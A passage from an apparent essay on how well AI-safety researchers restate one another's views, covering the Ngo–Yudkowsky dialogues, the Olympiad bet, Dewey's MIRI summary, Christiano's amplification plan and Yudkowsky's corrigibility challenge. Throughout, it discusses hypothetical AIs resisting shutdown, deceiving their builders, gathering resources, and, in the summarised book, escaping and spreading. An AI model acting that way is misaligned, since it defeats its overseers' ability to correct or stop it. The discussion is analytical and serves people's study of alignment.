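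Somebody had used the bacterium to explain part of the intuition in a few paragraphs that a sceptic could use, without homework exercises. The example does not show that a trained AI would resist its makers, since natural selection has had billions of years to remove waste from bacteria.

### What the participants said had changed

At the end of the third session, Ngo said that he had "a pretty reasonable broad outline" of Yudkowsky's views but had not changed his mind much. He thought this was plausibly because he had not yet taken the time to absorb them. He expected his opinions to move toward Yudkowsky's once he did, though probably not most of the way. Eleven days later, Ngo set out his own case in *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*. He started from the fact that AIs had beaten people at chess and other famous challenges with far less generality than anyone had expected. MIRI reports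 that he still expected narrow AI to become superhuman at many kinds of scientific research.

In a later comment, Ngo said he now understood consequentialism well enough to invent analogies for it about as good as one Soares had used. Soares had compared a strong plan to a laser that must refocus itself in fog and steer around mirrors to hit a distant target. People who try to switch the AI off are like the fog, so a plan that is good at overcoming obstacles will tend to overcome them too. Ngo still could not tell why Yudkowsky found the idea so much more compelling than he did. Yudkowsky might understand its details better, or the two might differ in how much they trusted neat, general ideas.

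Yudkowsky's changes were mostly to his own wording. He had told Ngo that he expected AGI to kill everyone before anybody commercialised self-driving cars. In November he called this incautious and replaced "expect" with "would very tentatively guess". Waymo now sells driverless taxi rides in several American cities, so the original prediction was wrong. He also decided he had been too modest in saying he felt no confidence about whether the world would spend years with AIs that could greatly increase economic output. On reflection, he would be very pleasantly surprised by five such years. On 14 September he had also conceded that, when he argued with the economist Robin Hanson in 2008, he had concentrated on AIs that improve themselves and missed the duller possibility that researchers could make great progress just by using much more computing power. He denied ever expecting self-improvement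 to bring AI to the human level, and said he had claimed only that it would take a capable AI much further.

On 6 November 2021, Shah emailed Ngo and Yudkowsky a draft summary of their sessions for his *Alignment Newsletter*. Yudkowsky objected to the phrase "main argument", because he had chosen his arguments to answer Ngo's questions and would have said different things to somebody else. Shah thought readers would want to know the main argument, but agreed to change the phrase. The published version, in Alignment Newsletter (2022), uses "His argument in this dialogue". Yudkowsky also rejected a sentence that predicted catastrophe "unless we find a way to constrain the goals" of the AI's plans, partly because he did not think in those terms and partly because it ruled out other solutions.

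Ngo also corrected Shah, who had credited him with the idea that narrow AI could save the world but not destroy it, because people would carry out only the good plans. Ngo did not endorse this, and thought that plenty of people would be willing to use such systems destructively. He also disliked the term "narrow AI" for what he had in mind. Nobody claims that understanding Ngo takes a rare talent. If a careful reader like Shah could still misstate both men in the same email, then Yudkowsky's frequent objections to other people's summaries are weak evidence that his critics lack a skill. Long, unedited conversations are hard to summarise, as Shah said in the email.

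MIRI's index also includes a reply in which Holden Karnofsky corrects Yudkowsky. Karnofsky helped to run Open Philanthropy, which had commissioned a report that compared computers with brains to estimate when AGI might arrive. Yudkowsky criticised the report in a dialogue he wrote. Karnofsky answered that the report was meant to give a soft upper limit on the date, not a best guess, and that it did not assume present methods would lead to AGI.

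### Christiano and the Olympiad bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky mainly argued about how suddenly AI would become powerful. Their discussion began on 14 September, when Yudkowsky wrote a running commentary on "Takeoff Speeds" and Christiano joined him. Christiano thought that the technology behind GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was already essentially the technology of AGI. He expected the technology's effects to grow gradually and predictably as people added computing power over the coming decades. Yudkowsky thought that nobody yet knew how to build AGI and that the discovery would surprise people. He expected that soon afterwards somebody would have a system that could save or destroy the world.

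Yudkowsky and Christiano had trouble finding a question that their forecasts answered differently and that would be settled before it was too late. In his essay, Christiano had defined a slow takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles over a single year. But Yudkowsky expected an AI to kill everyone before the economy grew anything like that fast. In a comment on the Ngo log, Shah pointed out that this made a one-year doubling a poor test. If Yudkowsky is right, economic statistics will look normal until the end, so ordinary growth supports him no more than it supports somebody who thinks AI is overrated.

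Their styles of forecasting also got in the way. Christiano extended trends, while Yudkowsky distrusted most precise forecasts, including his own. Ngo had run into the same difficulty when he asked for the least impressive thing that Yudkowsky thought AI could not do before the world ended. Yudkowsky eventually offered one: making two strawberries that were identical down to their cells and putting them on a plate. That is a clear prediction, but it can fail only if AI becomes extremely powerful. Ngo and Yudkowsky record that when Ngo asked another time whether GPT-3 was evidence for Christiano's view, Yudkowsky said it was some evidence for Dario Amodei's similar view, because Amodei had made something like an advance prediction of it.

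Christiano and Yudkowsky agreed about most ordinary progress, so to disagree usefully they needed an event that would be surprising if Christiano's trends held. They settled on whether an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad between 2022 and 2025. In this yearly contest, the best school students in the world have nine hours to solve six problems. Christiano put the chance below 8 per cent and Yudkowsky put it above 16 per cent. Christiano recorded the terms, which involved no money, on LessWrong in early 2022. He said that a gold medal would make him expect powerful AI sooner and think a sudden takeoff more likely.

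In July 2025, the last year of the bet, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that its AI had scored 35 points out of 42, exactly the mark needed for gold. Both systems solved five of the six problems and failed the last. Yudkowsky therefore won, although Christiano had also put the chance of an AI solving the hardest problem below 4 per cent, and no AI solved it.

Yudkowsky had thought an AI winning gold at least twice as likely as Christiano had, so somebody who trusted both forecasters equally beforehand should now favour Yudkowsky by about two to one on this sort of question. If no AI had won gold, the odds would have been only about 92 to 84 in Christiano's favour. Yudkowsky therefore risked little, and he too had considered gold unlikely. The result does not look much like a sudden leap, because Google DeepMind's systems had missed gold by a single point in 2024, though they had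 needed days for some problems.

A bet like this at least lets someone who shares neither man's intuitions compare them. But it tested their forecasts of progress in mathematics, and someone could have made the winning forecast without any view on consequentialism or the danger of strong search.

### Karnofsky and Soares narrow it down

Karnofsky and Soares used a different method to produce the clearest statement of the disagreement. In late 2022, Soares read drafts of Karnofsky's essays on AI risk and told him that they left out one of the main difficulties of alignment. Karnofsky wanted to know what it was, so they discussed it at length in writing. Karnofsky then drafted a summary, which they revised until both were reasonably happy with it, and he published it in March 2023.

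The summary describes a disagreement about training an AI to do scientific research good enough to make a real difference, including research on alignment. Soares believed this would almost certainly produce a dangerous AI unless people took precautions, and they had few ideas for what those precautions would be. He expected the AI to learn to pursue things that help with nearly any goal, such as staying in operation and gaining resources, and not to properly absorb the safe habits its trainers wanted. Karnofsky thought this might happen but was much less likely than Soares believed, at least with some training methods.

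Ngo had started from the same question in September 2021, when he proposed alignment research as the pivotal act. Shah had also picked it out and wished the debate had spent more time on it. Ngo, Shah and Karnofsky all arrived at roughly the same question, so it is probably a real disagreement between the camps rather than a misunderstanding between two people. The question has since become more practical, because AI companies now use their own models for a growing part of their research.

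### A missing skill or an unwritten argument

Yudkowsky attributes all this to his critics' lack of practice at seeing one simple structure in many different places. The strongest evidence for his explanation is Ngo's wrong prediction about planners. Ngo was able, patient and familiar with the field, but he still gave a stock argument where Yudkowsky saw something more basic. Yudkowsky also complained that people who give up one perpetual motion machine design a more complicated one, which fits some of what happened. Ngo accepted that all planning is consequentialist, then suggested a planner that considers only hypothetical situations. Yudkowsky granted that this would be somewhat safer, but pointed out that anybody could make it dangerous by describing the real world to it.

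Alternatively, Yudkowsky's case may contain steps he never wrote down. He said that the story that made the idea clear to him was unpublished, that the essays on different kinds of theory did not exist, and that his attempt with Cotra to explain the deep patterns was not yet public. He also came to the first session with his own guesses about where Ngo was stuck, and later admitted that this made him look as though he was avoiding Ngo's questions. The missing pieces helped when they did appear. Ngo made good use of the laser analogy and the bacteria, and Soares could often say in one sentence what Yudkowsky and Ngo had been trying to express for half an hour.

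Ngo's position was between these two. He agreed that people learn alignment partly by working on many specific problems, and he thought that Yudkowsky's reasons for rejecting particular proposals were valuable training for others. But he resisted the demand that people without this training trust the intuitions it produces. Ngo wrote that Yudkowsky could reasonably trust his own intuitions, but that an observer who cannot inspect them is entitled to ask for evidence that they are accurate.

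If the critics lack a skill, better essays should help little and worked examples should help a lot. If the argument is unfinished, writing it out should change some minds or show where it fails. Nobody tried either properly in 2021. Yudkowsky never found the exercises, and he and Ngo talked for about ten hours, whereas Collins spent years among physicists before he could pass as one. The dialogues are therefore weak evidence about whether somebody could learn Yudkowsky's intuition through long immersion.

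The conversations count against a stronger claim that people sometimes make on MIRI's behalf, that anyone who understood the view would accept it. By the end, Ngo could restate the view to Soares's satisfaction, predict some of the reasons behind it and make up new analogies for it, and he still thought it was probably too confident. He may have been missing whatever makes the view convincing, but if so, he passed most of the tests available in conversation without it.

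## Attempts to state a rival's view of AI risk

Ngo had to restate Yudkowsky's view within minutes, while Yudkowsky was typing his next objection. Other researchers have taken months to describe a rival's view in writing, so haste doesn't explain any errors they made. Some also showed their drafts to the people they were describing.

### A funder writes MIRI's argument

In 2017 Daniel Dewey led technical AI safety work at Open Philanthropy, which funded MIRI but had publicly expressed strong reservations about MIRI's research. *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* (Dewey, 2017) sets out the case for that research and then his doubts.

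Highly reliable agent design was MIRI's attempt to describe, completely and from first principles, how an ideal agent should reason and make decisions. One of its topics was logical uncertainty. The rules of Go determine who wins from any position if both sides play perfectly, but no computer can finish the calculation, so a Go program must treat the answer as uncertain even though it has all the facts. Standard probability theory assumes that a reasoner knows everything that follows from its beliefs, so it doesn't cover this case.

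Dewey stated MIRI's case in four steps. Advanced AI will have a huge impact, and people will be unable to intervene once some systems are capable enough. Designers who have no satisfying account of how such a system should reason will make many mistakes. Even minor mistakes are likely to cause a catastrophe. Designers therefore need such an account before they build the system.

Dewey had talked to MIRI's researchers many times and often came away without a crisp statement of their reasons. He and his colleagues then spent more than 100 hours on conversations and drafts, trying to write more detailed versions of the argument. These versions did not seem to capture MIRI's views, and he and his colleagues did not find them very understandable or persuasive, so he went back to the simple argument.

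Soares called it "a decent summary" in the comments but corrected the third step. In his version, many small-looking mistakes early in a design can make the finished system extremely hard to align. He compared them to the decision in the early 1970s to have the programming language C mark the end of a piece of text with a zero instead of storing its length. The choice seemed minor, but it still causes security holes, because a program that doesn't check the length of its input can write over other parts of its memory.

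Soares also thought a serious flaw would most likely stop the system from working rather than cause a catastrophe. If a safety-conscious team asked how its project would fail, he would predict that the team would either never reach AGI or clearly see that its system was misaligned and not know how to fix it in time. Dewey said this was particularly helpful. Someone who had learned only Dewey's four steps and was posing as a MIRI researcher would probably have answered the same question by describing an AI that kills everyone.

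They also disagreed about "unknown unknowns". Dewey thought MIRI wanted a general theory mainly as protection against failures that nobody could foresee. Soares said MIRI often had foreseeable kinds of failure in mind, but added that it worked on logical uncertainty without picturing any particular failure. This confused Dewey, because it seemed to support his own account. MIRI replied that it expected three kinds of failure: an AI may steer towards extreme solutions, its goal may match the intended one only until it becomes more capable, or it may have reason to mislead its programmers. MIRI hoped a better theory would help with all three at once, and did not match each research problem to one failure. Dewey was therefore right that MIRI did not choose its problems to prevent particular failures, but wrong that it was mainly worried about unforeseeable ones.

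MIRI's approval is weaker evidence than it looks, because Dewey's employer helped fund MIRI. That gave MIRI reasons to be polite about his summary and to want the case to sound strong. His summary also didn't settle the matter for others. Three years later, the LessWrong post *Plausible cases for HRAD work* (2020) still treated it as an open question which arguments could justify making this research the main priority.

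Dewey could restate the view and answer some new questions from within it, but he found it harder to judge work by MIRI's standards. He looked for cases where a complete theory of this kind had helped anyone predict or fix a problem in a real AI system, and found none. Soares thought that was reasonable, but he had other successes in mind, such as the work of Shannon, Turing and Bayes, whose theories later engineers used to choose their tools. Soares wasn't sure whether he and Dewey had misunderstood each other or disagreed about how useful such principles are in practice.

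Open Philanthropy had also asked seven computer science professors and a graduate student to review five of MIRI's papers. The reviewers did not value the work as MIRI did, but Dewey thought they generally described the papers' questions and conclusions accurately. Some found individual results novel and impressive, but the reviews left Open Philanthropy thinking that the research had little potential to reduce the danger. Dewey considered whether MIRI's unusual style had put the reviewers off, as he thought it had put off philosophers. Most philosophers had ignored MIRI's work on decision theory, although the few who studied it closely were impressed. He decided that style was probably not enough to explain the reviews, because reviewers reacting to it would have been more dismissive and less accurate.

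A commenter pointed out that all four of the technical advisers Open Philanthropy had used, including Christiano and Dario Amodei, either came from machine learning or favoured methods based on it, and so might share a blind spot. Another commenter replied that he could hardly think of anyone outside MIRI who knew its work better than Christiano, who had started out pursuing MIRI's approach before he moved towards machine learning. This matters for the claim about intuitions because Christiano had worked on MIRI's problems as well as reading its arguments, which is close to the training that Ribeiro or Dreyfus would ask for, and he still came to disagree.

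Dewey ended with a 10 per cent credence that the research, if it matured, would significantly help people build aligned AI. He thought it would be wrong to give MIRI's more optimistic researchers only a 1 per cent chance of being closer to the truth than he was, because they were thoughtful and had a good record. He gave their judgement some weight even though he couldn't reconstruct the reasons for it, and he supported continued funding for some of the work. This is a reasonable answer to the chief executive's problem, but it depends on being able to tell whose judgement deserves weight, which Yudkowsky thinks outsiders are also bad at.

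Several readers found Christiano's approach easier to understand than MIRI's, including one who had followed MIRI since 2011 and spent more time on its arguments. Dewey agreed. Another reader suspected that Christiano's approach seemed clearer because few people had yet criticised it, while MIRI's arguments had become more complicated by answering far more objections. Christiano replied that his proposals were concrete enough to attack, since he was already writing pseudocode.

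### A FAQ that Christiano corrected

Alex Zhu's *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (2018) answered about thirty questions on Christiano's plan, most of them phrased as a sceptic would phrase them. Zhu was not a rival, and he called the plan one of the most exciting approaches to AI safety. But he had been very confused by it and had asked Christiano for clarification many times.

The plan starts with a weak AI assistant that people can supervise closely. Many copies of it work together on problems too hard for one copy. The designers then train a new assistant to do the same work faster, while the group of old assistants checks its behaviour and questions it about its reasons. The new assistant is stronger than any single old one but weaker than the group, so the group should be able to catch it in a lie. The group cannot check everything, so it makes occasional thorough checks and punishes deception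 heavily, like a tax authority that audits a few companies. The designers repeat this process until they have a very capable assistant.

Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree most about why the assistants should stay corrigible through many rounds. Dewey and Zhu both quote a passage from Christiano's blog in which he says an AI needs "only the vaguest understanding of humans" to guess that its user would not approve of being killed. In his view, an AI that is roughly right about what people want will ask them before doing anything drastic and let them correct its other mistakes. He therefore thinks corrigibility has a simple core, and that a somewhat corrigible assistant will want to become more so. MIRI's researchers expect a capable AI to resist correction unless somebody has solved the problem that the stamp-collecting agent illustrates.

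According to Zhu's note, Christiano had no major disagreement with the FAQ, would have put many small points differently, and endorsed it as a reasonable account of his views. Earlier drafts contained serious errors that Christiano asked him to correct. The published FAQ therefore shows how well Zhu and Christiano together could state Christiano's view. Zhu's first draft would be better evidence of how well a sympathetic and persistent reader understood it, but he did not publish that draft.

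Zhu did more than restate. To explain why a modest reasoner with enough time could do very difficult work, he supposed that somebody with an IQ of 180 could prove Fermat's last theorem from arithmetic in 2,000 years. He then supposed that a person with an IQ 20 points lower needs 100 years to make one year of the smarter person's progress, and went down three such steps:

2,000 × 100 × 100 × 100 = 2,000,000,000

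On these assumptions, someone with an IQ of 120 could prove the theorem in two billion years. The calculation assumes that more time always makes up for less ability, which is the point in dispute, and Zhu reports that Christiano himself thinks chimpanzees fall below the threshold where this works. The argument is weak, but it is some evidence of the fourth ability, since Zhu presents it as his own and Christiano did not object to it.

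Zhu also admitted that he was still confused about how a thought experiment called HCH related to the thinking of the assistants that the plan would actually produce. In HCH, a person answers a question by passing parts of it to copies of himself, who can do the same. One commenter was confused too, and said the FAQ had upset his earlier understanding of the same point. Another thought the FAQ's claim that the AI would "substantially assist" people undersold the plan, because Christiano wanted aligned systems to be at least 90 per cent as efficient as unaligned competitors.

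A reader later wrote that the FAQ was the first thing that made him feel he understood the whole agenda, and a major reason he came to work on it. Dewey's readers also praised his post, and one called it the most illuminating thing they had read about MIRI's work in some time.

### Yudkowsky restates Christiano

Yudkowsky read the FAQ and asked how far Christiano endorsed it, because he didn't want to argue at length with someone else's version of Christiano's views. Zhu's note about Christiano's approval answers that question. Yudkowsky then guessed that he and Christiano differed on two points. He expected much more trouble than Christiano did in getting trained systems to do what their builders want, which he called "Project Chaos and Software Despair". He also doubted that corrigibility had a simple core that trainers could find by rewarding an AI for thoughts that looked corrigible.

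To illustrate the first point, Yudkowsky said that in the world Christiano believed in, generative adversarial networks (GANs) would have pretty much worked the first time anybody tried them. GANs are pairs of neural networks, one of which makes fake images while the other tries to detect them, and they had a reputation for being very hard to train.

Christiano answered that they did. Ian Goodfellow, who invented generative adversarial networks, has said that he thought of them over drinks and had them working that night. Christiano also said the example mattered little to his position. He was comfortable with a lot of tinkering, as long as the amount did not grow with the size of the project and researchers could do it while AI was still improving. So Yudkowsky had got the history wrong and had also picked something that Christiano's view does not predict.

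In one comment, Yudkowsky wrote replies for "the imaginary Paul in my head". Paul Christiano said another part of the comment responded to a misreading of his proposal, and suggested leaving that topic until other things were clearer.

A reader following the exchange doubted that Yudkowsky and Christiano were getting far. He thought most of the progress came from Christiano rejecting Yudkowsky's interpretations, which is slow because there are many more wrong interpretations than right ones. He asked why they hadn't sat down together for a weekend. Another reader preferred that they argue in public. When the two did talk at length three years later, they spent most of the time on how suddenly AI would become powerful.

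Yudkowsky had read Christiano's work for years, and nobody suggests that he lacks the talent to understand it. Yet he misreads Christiano about as badly as his own critics misread him. Because he makes these mistakes about a view that does not claim to rest on a special intuition, similar mistakes by his critics are poor evidence that they lack one.

### Wentworth's smallest change

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who writes on LessWrong as johnswentworth, tried a different method. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (johnswentworth, 2024), he asks readers to imagine two people's beliefs as computer programs that are identical except for one number, which is 5 in one program and 0.3 in the other. The two programs may still give very different answers to many questions. Wentworth calls the difference in that number a "delta". To find his delta with someone, he looks for the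 smallest change to his own beliefs that would make him reach that person's conclusions.

He said he was not trying to pass Yudkowsky's intellectual (also called ideological) Turing test, because he was still using his own concepts. But if his delta changes the right number, he should be able to make that change, reason normally, and answer new questions much as Yudkowsky would.

Wentworth guessed that Yudkowsky rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that very different minds studying the same world will settle on roughly the same concepts. A person and an AI might both have the concept of a tree, for instance, because it is a useful way to divide up the world. Wentworth thinks the hypothesis is probably true. If it is false, a powerful AI may have no internal concept that corresponds to what its makers want, and training cannot attach its goals to a concept it does not have.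 Wentworth thought that rejecting the hypothesis would by itself bring him much closer to Yudkowsky's pessimism.

Yudkowsky replied that it was partly right. He would not be surprised if an AI had thoughts about electrons much like ours. He expected the match to get worse for concepts about actions, and much worse for concepts that depend on how the thinker itself works. For example, "easy to understand" depends on what a particular mind finds easy, so an AI might have no corresponding concept. He thought corrigibility and human values were also concepts of this kind. He added that most people mistake concept boundaries that depend on their own minds for facts about the world, though he gave Wentworth some credit for being able to tell the difference. Yudkowsky was again attributing a disagreement to a difference in skill, but this time he described the skill precisely enough for a reader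 to practise it on a list of concepts.

He then raised a separate worry, which he said was probably the source of more of the disagreement. He doubted that present training methods could reliably make the AI pursue the right concept, even if it had that concept.

A simple model shows why Wentworth could easily have missed this. Suppose alignment succeeds only if the AI has the right concept and training points the AI at it. Somebody who gives each of these an 80 per cent chance expects success 64 per cent of the time. Cutting either chance to 5 per cent lowers that to 4 per cent, so nobody can infer from the result which number a pessimist has changed. The two versions do imply different experimental results. Researchers who look inside a trained network should find few concepts they recognise if the trouble is with concepts, but if it is with training, they may find plenty and still fail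 to control which one the AI acts on.

Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* did worse. It traces their disagreement to whether checking an answer is much easier than producing one. Christiano's plan relies on checking being easier, since the old assistants have to check work they could not have done as quickly themselves. This is plainly true of some mathematical problems, since anybody can multiply two numbers to check a factorisation that took a computer weeks to find. Wentworth thinks it is often false elsewhere, and one of his examples is an air conditioner. A portable unit with a single hose blows indoor air out of the window, which draws warm air in through gaps in the house, and most buyers never notice how much cooling they lose.

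The moderator who picked out the post for LessWrong's readers thought it captured much of the difference in one idea, and invited somebody from the other side, such as a researcher at Christiano's Alignment Research Center, to say whether it was accurate. Christiano commented that he did not think it was accurate at all, and that he did not expect to be able to explain the disagreement well enough for a productive discussion.

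Unlike Libresco's Christian and atheist judges, who guessed between strangers, Christiano was judging a description of his own view, so his verdict has to count for more than the moderator's. Yet the moderator's praise shows that a wrong account of someone's view can persuade informed readers. Christiano's answer also resembles MIRI's complaint. He said in effect that Wentworth had missed something that Christiano could not easily describe, although nobody claims that Christiano's view rests on a rare talent. People may have trouble passing on their reasons partly because they hold many connected opinions and have little time to write them out.

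### Shapira plays Hanson

In the summer of 2024, Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast *Doom Debates* and expects AI to cause a catastrophe, debated the economist Robin Hanson, who had argued with Yudkowsky in 2008. To prepare, Shapira held a separate session in which he argued as Hanson would, and he called it an ideological Turing test. The judge shared Shapira's view of the danger.

An imitation of Hanson judged by someone who fears AI is practice for an ideological Turing test rather than a test in Caplan's sense, which requires judges who hold the imitated view. Libresco's results show why this matters: the atheists who rated her Christian entries gave the top mark to an atheist. A judge who fears AI can tell whether the imitation sounds like the Hanson he has read or heard about, but would have trouble noticing an argument that Hanson would never use.

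The debate was a better check, because Hanson spoke for himself, but someone who had read his work could have predicted many of his arguments. Hanson has argued in print for years that technology improves through many small innovations spread over many firms, so no single project is likely to overtake the rest of the world. He also argues that earlier accelerations in growth, such as the arrival of farming and of industry, give a rough guide to the next one, and that our descendants' values would drift away from ours even without AI. Reproducing these arguments would show that an imitator could restate Hanson's view. A better test would ask Shapira, before the debate, questions that Hanson had not already answered in print, and then ask Hanson the same questions during it. A live opponent is useful because he will usually object at once when someone misstates his view.

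### A dispute about reading the book

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which presents MIRI's case to general readers. Clara Collier reviewed it in *Asterisk*, the magazine she edits, and found it less coherent than their earlier work. Among other complaints, she thought their claim that humanity gets only one chance depended on something like an intelligence explosion, in which an AI able to improve AI would set off a rapid series of further improvements, and that the book did too little to defend this idea. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, replied on LessWrong that she had misunderstood the argument and that it does not need an intelligence explosion.

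Harms is right about what the book argues. The book claims there is a single chance to get an AI's goals right. Before some point, an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to stop people from changing its goals. After that point it could do both, so its goals have to be right already. The book compares this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test as much as they like on the ground but cannot bring back for repairs. The comparison doesn't depend on how quickly the engineers worked. In the book's story about an AI called Sable, the AI first escapes, spreads and gathers resources. It doesn't begin by making itself smarter because it can't be sure that a smarter successor would share its goals.

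Collier's doubt still has some merit, because speed determines how much people can learn during the safe period. If AI improves slowly, researchers will have years to study systems that are nearly dangerous, and the systems they finally have to trust may differ only a little from ones they have already tested. If it improves in a jump, they will have to rely on tests of something much weaker. The story of Sable involves such a jump, when a new way of running the AI on a great many chips at once makes it far more capable than its makers had expected. A reader who expects gradual change could accept everything the book says about the two periods and still think the chances of getting through are much better than the book claims. Christiano has held roughly that position for years.

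Collier's mistake is understandable for someone who knows MIRI's history. Yudkowsky concentrated on self-improvement when he argued with Hanson in 2008, so somebody who had learned MIRI's view from the older writing would expect the new book's argument to depend on an intelligence explosion. Collins had made the same kind of mistake about gravity gradients.

Harms was not impartial either, since he worked with the authors. But any reader could check his accusation against the book, without having a security mindset or a view on how likely catastrophe is. Most of the corrections that MIRI's researchers have made to other people's summaries, including Soares's rewriting of Dewey's third step, are likewise about what MIRI says, which a critic can learn by asking. It is harder to learn this way why MIRI's researchers are so much more certain of their conclusion than Dewey or Christiano is. Dewey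 and his colleagues still had only the simple case after more than 100 hours.

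## MIRI's 2022 challenges to write what its researchers would write

Dewey tried to state MIRI's case, but Yudkowsky thinks that even an accurate statement of it would show little about a reader's ability. In June 2022 he published *AGI Ruin*, a long numbered list of reasons why he expects AGI to kill everyone. He wrote that his peers would be people who could have written the list from scratch without prompting, rather than people who can read it and nod along. He argued that finding the mistakes it must contain takes the same ability as writing it.

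In some ways the list is more modest than its title. Yudkowsky does not call the problem impossible, and he thinks a textbook from a hundred years in the future would let people build a safe superintelligence in about six months. He would also accept an AI that carried out one enormous task with less than an even chance of killing more than a billion people. But he argues that builders have no such textbook and, as he and Soares later argued in their book, will get only one try. Any good behaviour they teach a weak system has to survive a large increase in its abilities. He also expects an AI to start deceiving its builders only when it is very capable, and he reasons that if deception is typical in this way, about half of the other faults will appear even later.

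Yudkowsky found it telling that nobody else had written such a list in the five years or so when he was busy with other things, though he acknowledged that somebody might have known all of it without being able to write it clearly. But the lack of other lists reflects motivation as well as ability. People who agreed with him had little reason to write up views that everyone associated with him, and people who disagreed had none. The most popular comment under the post claimed that many other people could have written a list like it, and somebody asked Yudkowsky why he had not challenged them to.

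### A day to beat an afternoon's work

Yudkowsky answered on 19 June, two hours after Christiano published a long response to the list. In *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag*, Yudkowsky (2022) set a test because people had asked for one, though he disliked the idea. He thought such tests persuade nobody, and he admitted that he would often fail a test that someone else had built around something they found easy.

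At the time he was co-writing an online novel whose authors take turns writing passages called tags. One afternoon he was writing a tag of about 2,000 words on the principles designers might build into a limited AI so that it could do a single task without destroying the world. He said he would publish it in a day or so and invited readers to write something better first.

Yudkowsky gave four examples of what he meant by a principle. Low impact means changing little beyond what the task requires, and shutdownability means that people can switch the system off. A myopic system considers only the near future. Quantilization, which he credited to Jessica Taylor, means choosing at random from, say, the best tenth of ordinary options instead of the very best one, which may be something bizarre. So far as he knew, he had invented every principle of this kind except myopia and quantilization. One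 reader credited myopia to Christiano. Another thought low impact was so easy to propose that Yudkowsky was probably not the first. Yudkowsky had already partly agreed, writing that ideas like low impact had always seemed easy to propose and much harder to make work, in which case he had asked his readers to do the easier part.

More than a dozen people posted ideas, and several said how long they had taken. The quickest spent about half an hour and skipped the list, instead describing an ideal AI that wants correction, lets a programmer alter it while it is running, and honestly explains what each change did. Another spent an hour, past bedtime and after a pint, and used OpenAI's text generator for part of the answer. A self-described total amateur also took an hour, and warned that anyone whose list was not much better should pause before working on AI. The most elaborate entry took two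 hours and was written as an alien's encyclopedia article, with references to other articles that do not exist.

One reader objected that people who could do this well tend to be busy and could not do it at such short notice. This limits the test, because with a day's warning it mostly samples people who were reading LessWrong that day.

The alignment researcher Jan Kulveit took about 40 minutes to write 15 principles in five groups. He tried to use Yudkowsky's terms instead of his usual ones, so his entry was partly an imitation. A reply called it "Best list so far, imo; it's what to beat". Kulveit was not very impressed by the exercise, and thought a capable writer with GPT-3 and the existing literature could expand his list to ten times the length in a few hours to a few days. He said he would happily agree that Yudkowsky was better than anybody else at writing this kind of fiction about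 alignment, but he understood Yudkowsky to be claiming that nobody else could invent the principles.

### Kulveit's list beside Yudkowsky's

Yudkowsky's text is set in dath ilan, an imaginary civilisation that wants to build AI slowly. Its researchers plan how they would build a crude, limited system if an emergency forced them to hurry. The text circulates on LessWrong as *corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan* and has 16 headings.

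The table compares it with Kulveit's list and with one by Lauro Langosco, who wrote his before reading others' comments and said most of his points were unoriginal. "Same" means the entrant proposed the same restriction, even if under a different name. "Partly" means the entrant covered only some of it or proposed something else with a similar purpose.

| Yudkowsky's principle | Kulveit | Langosco |
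|---|---|---|
| The AI has no conscious experience | No | No |
| Its task is bounded in space, time, knowledge and effort | Partly: thinking becomes more costly the longer it goes on | Same |
| It settles for adequate solutions | Same | Same |
| It ignores tiny probabilities and treats no outcome as enormously good or bad | No | No |
| It has a low impact | Same: a penalty for affecting distant places | Same |
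| It works on short-term subtasks | Same | Same |
| Separate components ask safety questions about its plans | Partly: outside watchdogs, and other AIs that attack its plans | No |
| It prefers ordinary solutions to exotic ones | No | Partly: it stays close to what a person would do |
| It thinks in concepts its operators understand | Same | No |
| Operators do some of the dangerous thinking themselves | Partly: it asks people about its task | Partly: it submits its plans for approval |
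| Its limits state what is allowed, not what is forbidden | No | No |
| It has an off-switch, and so does everything it builds | No | Same |
| It does not model other minds in detail | No | Same |
| Its design is not close to that of an AI that would do the worst thing possible | No | Partly: it does not infer people's goals and pursue them |
| It learns only what its task requires, one subject at a time | No | No |
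| It understands corrigibility well enough to fill in what the designers forgot | No | Partly: it thinks about its own flaws as its operators would |

Kulveit had the same idea as Yudkowsky under four headings, part of the idea under three, and nothing under nine. Langosco had the same idea under six, part of it under four, and nothing under six. By this count, Kulveit's entry, which drew the reply "it's what to beat", was further from Yudkowsky's text than Langosco's. Another reader of the three lists might count several more or fewer matches.

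But Yudkowsky's challenge had already revealed five of the headings. It named low impact, shutdownability and myopia, and described a bounded system with a single task, and quantilization is one way to settle for an adequate solution. Under the other eleven headings, Kulveit had one full match and two partial ones, and Langosco had one full match and four partial ones. Even these may come from shared reading, because Yudkowsky had written about some of the principles before and the entrants knew the same literature.

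Yudkowsky warns against several of Kulveit's remaining ideas. For example, Kulveit wanted the AI to be unsure whether it was living in a simulation, presumably so that it would behave in case its makers were watching. Yudkowsky worried that an AI that took this possibility seriously might decide that hostile aliens had built the simulation to manipulate it, and change its plans to suit them. He would rather it did not think about other minds at all.

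Kulveit also proposed checking the AI's plans with a model of human values. Yudkowsky would keep an exact account of human values out of any system built in a hurry, because if an AI knows precisely what people want and tries to maximise it, a single sign error could make it minimise it instead. Kulveit also suggested an AI whose ultimate goal is to stop existing, and which does its task because that is the easiest way to achieve that goal. Such an AI would not resist being switched off, but it might try to make its operators switch it off, which Yudkowsky's text explicitly rules out.

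These conflicts are more informative than the nine gaps, because Kulveit might have accepted the rule about stating what is allowed as soon as somebody mentioned it, whereas on simulations and human values he had made a different judgement about what is safe. Some of the gaps also don't measure his ability. Yudkowsky explains that he bans conscious experience because it would be wrong to create a conscious being for such a purpose, not for safety reasons. He had asked his readers for safety principles, so they could hardly have guessed this one.

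The counts also lack a baseline like the one that genuine atheists provided in Libresco's tests. Nobody asked Soares or any other MIRI researcher to write a list without seeing Yudkowsky's. If Soares had written one and matched only six headings, Langosco would have done as well as a colleague of Yudkowsky's who had discussed the subject with him for years.

### A question of taste

Christiano commented in the thread that he thought a list of principles was the wrong way to approach corrigibility. He wanted to know what makes a system corrigible, and did not see what anyone would do with a long list of features such as "shuts down when asked". He predicted that the result would "come down to a question of taste", because participants would disagree about which ideas were interesting or useful. He thought the same about the claim that nobody else could have written "AGI Ruin".

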